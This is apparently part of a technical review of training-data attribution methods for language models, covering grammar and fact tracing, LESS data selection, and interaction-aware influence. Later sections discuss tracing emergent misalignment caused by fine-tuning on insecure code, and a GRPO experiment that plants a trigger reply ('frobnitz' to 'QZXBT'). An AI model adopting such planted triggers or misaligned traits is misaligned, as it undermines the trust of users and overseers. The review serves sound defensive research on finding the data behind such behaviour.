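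Sindlinger and colleagues' main grammar experiment used the same model and paired sentences as their comparison of K-FAC schemes. They again scored each training sentence by the difference between its influence on the grammatical version and on the ungrammatical one. The model has 356 million parameters and was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, from which they searched a sample of 5 million sentences. They used random signs to project the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 dimensions on each side. With four weight matrices in each of 24 layers, this gives about 393,000 numbers per sentence, six times as many as TrackStar kept for a model more than 20 times larger.

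The table shows the two models' accuracy and the average share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the phenomenon (Precision@10). All three attribution methods scale the gradients to unit length.

| Grammatical example | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
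| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the most precise method on all four phenomena. The three methods used projections of the same size, so the large differences between them come mainly from how they correct for curvature. TrackStar's low score on questions such as "Which girls ran?" may be a side effect of its mixed matrix, which suppresses what the queries have in common. Factual prompts share an irrelevant template, but what grammar queries share can be the construction the search is meant to find.

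BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives such as "himself", did about as well as K-FAC on the questions, and was less precise on the other two phenomena. The perfect score is weak evidence of BM25's general ability. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ in only one word, so subtracting their keyword scores amounts to searching for that word. Sindlinger and colleagues also identified reflexive sentences by their word forms, so almost any sentence containing the word counted as correct.

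Many of the sentences counted as misses were relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model connect "boy" with "his" and therefore with "himself". The labels also contain errors, so even a perfect search could not score 100% against them. In a hand check of the filter for questions, only 62% of the sentences it selected had the right structure, and it missed 38% of the sentences with that structure.

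There is also no sign that projection caused the weak results on reflexives. In the comparison of K-FAC schemes, query batching, which uses the full training gradients, was never the most precise. But the comparison was too small to rule out a slight loss from projection.

### Why the factual tests disagree about BM25

Sindlinger and colleagues took facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" from a benchmark of 7,731 and kept those whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts in the openly licensed corpus and 3,221 in a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens, on which they trained another model. For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both entities and, for less common entities, every sentence containing either one.

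Removing these sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the first corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences on the first corpus and 26% on Wikipedia mentioned both entities. TrackStar was the most precise method, closely followed by K-FAC.

BM25 did worse than the gradient methods here, the opposite of Chang and colleagues' result, but the two experiments used different queries. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the contribution of "Paris", so BM25 favors sentences that contain "France" but not "Germany". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. The gradient rankings hardly changed, because the correct answer accounted for most of the gradient score.

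It is also uncertain whether the model learned these facts from the removed sentences. On Wikipedia, the full model recalled 261 facts that the filtered model did not, but the filtered model recalled 158 that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the filtered model's gains to the removal of competing answers. If Warsaw disappears from the data, for example, the model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably also contributed, since they trained each model only once and shuffled the data separately. Some of the 261 facts may therefore depend little on the removed sentences, and a low Precision@10 for those would not be a failure of attribution.

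On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Verbless fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to unit normalisation, which scales every gradient to the same length and so gives a name in a three-word text as much total weight as everything in a long sentence. Without normalisation, Chang and colleagues found that long texts filled the top of the list instead. Both biases come from the score itself and would remain with uncompressed gradients.

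### Choosing fine-tuning data with LESS

Choosing data is more forgiving of noise than finding the source of one fact, because errors in individual scores matter less when thousands of examples are selected together. LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, set the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a small random part of the candidate data and save checkpoints. This trains only the thin LoRA matrices, which typically have around a hundredth as many parameters as the model.
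2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient with respect to the LoRA matrices and convert it into the update that the Adam optimiser would make. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient and carries over part of its previous updates, so its step can point in a different direction from the gradient.
3. Multiply each update by a random matrix and store the result.
4. Compute and project the plain gradients of a few examples of the target task, and average them.
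5. Take the cosine between each candidate's projected update and the target average, add up the cosines over the checkpoints with more weight for higher learning rates, and train on the candidates with the highest totals.

LESS is a version of TracIn with unit-length vectors and Adam updates. It does not invert a projected curvature matrix, so projection adds only the usual noise to inner products. At $k = 8{,}192$, the size used in DATE-LM, this noise is about 0.011 for a cosine near zero. QLESS stores the same projected vectors with fewer bits.

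Xia and colleagues reported that training on the 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples that LESS ranked highest often worked better than training on all of them. They used older models such as Llama 2. In a more recent test on Llama-3.1-8B, LESS did worse on average than choosing 5% at random.

The test comes from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from the same pool separately for each of seven tasks, then fine-tuned the original model on each selection with five random seeds. In the table, "additive influence" means choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores. This method and the interaction-aware method both use gradients compressed with LoGra.

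| Task | Random | Additive influence | LESS | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 41.8 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
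| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| **Average** | **63.0** | **57.3** | **61.2** | **66.9** |

LESS's low average comes almost entirely from AQuA. Without that task it would average 69.9, slightly above the 69.4 for random selection. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%. A score of 8.8% suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to give an answer in the expected form, which is a different problem from selecting data that don't teach algebra. This is a serious failure for anyone relying on LESS, but it does not show that LESS is generally worse than random selection. Heo and colleagues also ran LESS themselves, as a baseline for their own method.

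Two methods that compare representations instead of gradients had similar averages, 61.1 for RDS+ and 61.8 for NV-Embed. They had the highest scores on GSM8K, about 58%. Heo and colleagues think this is because GSM8K's short arithmetic problems closely resemble one another, so a search for similar texts finds suitable training examples.

### Redundant selections

Additive influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. The interaction-aware method uses the same pipeline, including the projection, and adds only a term for overlap between examples. That term raised the average by almost ten points, so most of the failure must come from adding up individual scores.

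If two training examples are nearly identical, each can look very useful, but the second adds little once the model has trained on the first. Heo and colleagues account for this by including the curvature of the target loss, $F_{\text{target}}$. Let $u_i = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$ be the parameter shift associated with example $i$. Adding a set $S$ to the training data then changes the target loss by approximately

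$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} g_{\text{query}}^{\top}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} u_i^{\top}F_{\text{target}}\,u_j.$$

The first sum is ordinary influence. The second is large when the examples push the model in similar directions. Its terms with $i = j$ correct for each example's own effect, and the others account for overlap between pairs.

Suppose example A would reduce the target loss by 1 according to its ordinary influence, and its own correction is 0.3, so adding it reduces the loss by 0.7. An exact copy of A has the same influence and correction, but its overlap with A subtracts another 0.6, so adding the copy as well reduces the loss by a further 0.1. An unrelated example with an influence of 0.8 and a correction of 0.3 would instead reduce it by 0.5. The copy ranks higher by additive influence, but the new method selects the unrelated example. The software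 selects examples one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the estimated loss given those already selected.

The same redundancy appears in small networks. When Heo and colleagues selected handwritten digits by additive influence, small selections contained only a few of the ten digits, and the retrained network did worse than one trained on a random selection. In six tests that removed groups of similar examples and retrained the model, adding the overlap term raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects by up to 0.67.

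None of these comparisons isolates the effect of projection on LESS. In DATE-LM, projection did not improve LESS's selections, which gives no reason to think that a larger $k$ would improve its results on AQuA. Projection could still make the overlap term less accurate, because that term depends on inner products between many pairs of selected examples.

### Changing the query to find unwanted behaviour

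Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make a language model behave badly on unrelated topics. This is called emergent misalignment, and it is hard to trace because the bad behaviour may share no words with the data that caused it. An influence query based on one harmful answer can return training texts about the same topic instead of the data that caused the behaviour.

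*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on a particular answer with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The direction can come from a simple classifier trained on the activations or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The query gradient then measures how changes in the parameters would strengthen or weaken the trait. This gradient covers the same parameters as an ordinary query gradient, so one store of projected training gradients could in principle serve both kinds of query.

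Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned in turn on misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. A language model judged how "evil" the answers were. On all four datasets, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless training examples better than ordinary influence functions. For one query about violent revenge, Concept Influence highlighted historical oppression and criminality, while ordinary influence functions highlighted legal terms and tax relief, which the text happened to mention.

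Several of the methods could select a small subset of the data that had a stronger effect than the full dataset. Training on all the insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on an influence-selected subset gave about 10%. This shows that the selected examples promote the trait as a group, but it provides little evidence that the individual scores rank them correctly.

Changing only the query made the results more relevant, so at least part of ordinary influence's bias towards shared words comes from using one specific text as the query. Keeping more dimensions per gradient would not fix that. Gradients may be unnecessary in some cases. Kowal and colleagues also tested methods that only measure how strongly each training text activates the trait's direction. These ran more than 20 times faster than the gradient methods and often did about as well, though gradients worked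 better when the fine-tuning data differed greatly from the test prompts.

One of the fast methods gave the best results on OpenAssistant Conversations, a public set of real dialogues. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38% to 67%, but also raised the share of harmful answers by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of dialogues that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with substantially fewer harmful answers.

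Jaburi and colleagues also applied attribution to this problem in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in that work, gradient similarity without curvature correction often matched EK-FAC.

### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training texts, and a reward determines which ones it learns from. Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace experiments planted a behaviour during this training so that its cause would be known. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first received ten examples that paired the made-up word "frobnitz" with the reply "QZXBT". It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

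The boosted responses caused the behaviour in an earlier, closely matched set-up. In three runs, retraining without them reduced the share of test prompts that produced the reply by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect. An accurate attribution method should therefore be able to find them.

The first test ranked responses by the gradient of the training step they belonged to. The table shows what share of the top n responses were boosted, where n is the total number of boosted responses.

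| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Simplified version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient length only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient length, which contains no information about the behaviour, did just as well as the cosine and TRAK rankings, which scored more than four times the level of chance. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the gradient is zero if all the responses receive the same reward. The bonus created differences, so steps with boosted responses tended to have long gradients.

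Among early steps with non-zero gradients, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. All the responses in a step share one gradient, so no gradient-based ranking can separate a boosted response from the others in its step, even without compression.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from saved checkpoints because the training logs had not kept the original texts. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a response with the planted reply above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance. In the third run, the cosine with the behaviour's gradient scored 0.652 and gradient length scored 0.721. Fluency, the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of a response, scored 0.724 without using gradients. By this stage the model had learned the reply so well that it also gave the highest probabilities to responses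 containing it.

After a correction for fluency, the results varied from run to run. A cosine score that also subtracted each group's average gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, while gradient length scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Nautiyal had set a standard in advance that the cosine score must clearly beat both chance and gradient length, and it did not meet this standard in any run. Generating new responses from the second run's checkpoint lowered the cosine result from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer clearly above chance.

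Projection is unlikely to explain this instability. With 65,536 numbers per gradient, the typical noise on a cosine near zero is about 0.004, and the relative error in a gradient's length is about 0.3%. Nautiyal did not repeat the ranking with full gradients, so projection could still have hidden very small differences between responses. But the success of fluency and gradient length shows that a method could score well on the test without finding the cause.

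The gradient of the made-up reply's own tokens gave a clearer signal, aligning in all three runs with a target built from the model's real responses. It did not align with a target made by pasting the reply at the start of an answer, where the cosines were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Both targets used the same projection, so the difference came from the context in which the reply appeared. Nautiyal considers attribution to individual tokens more promising than attribution to whole responses, because a whole response mixes the gradients of these few tokens with those of all the others. Attribution to individual tokens would require storing a separate projected gradient for every token, which takes hundreds of times as much storage for long responses.
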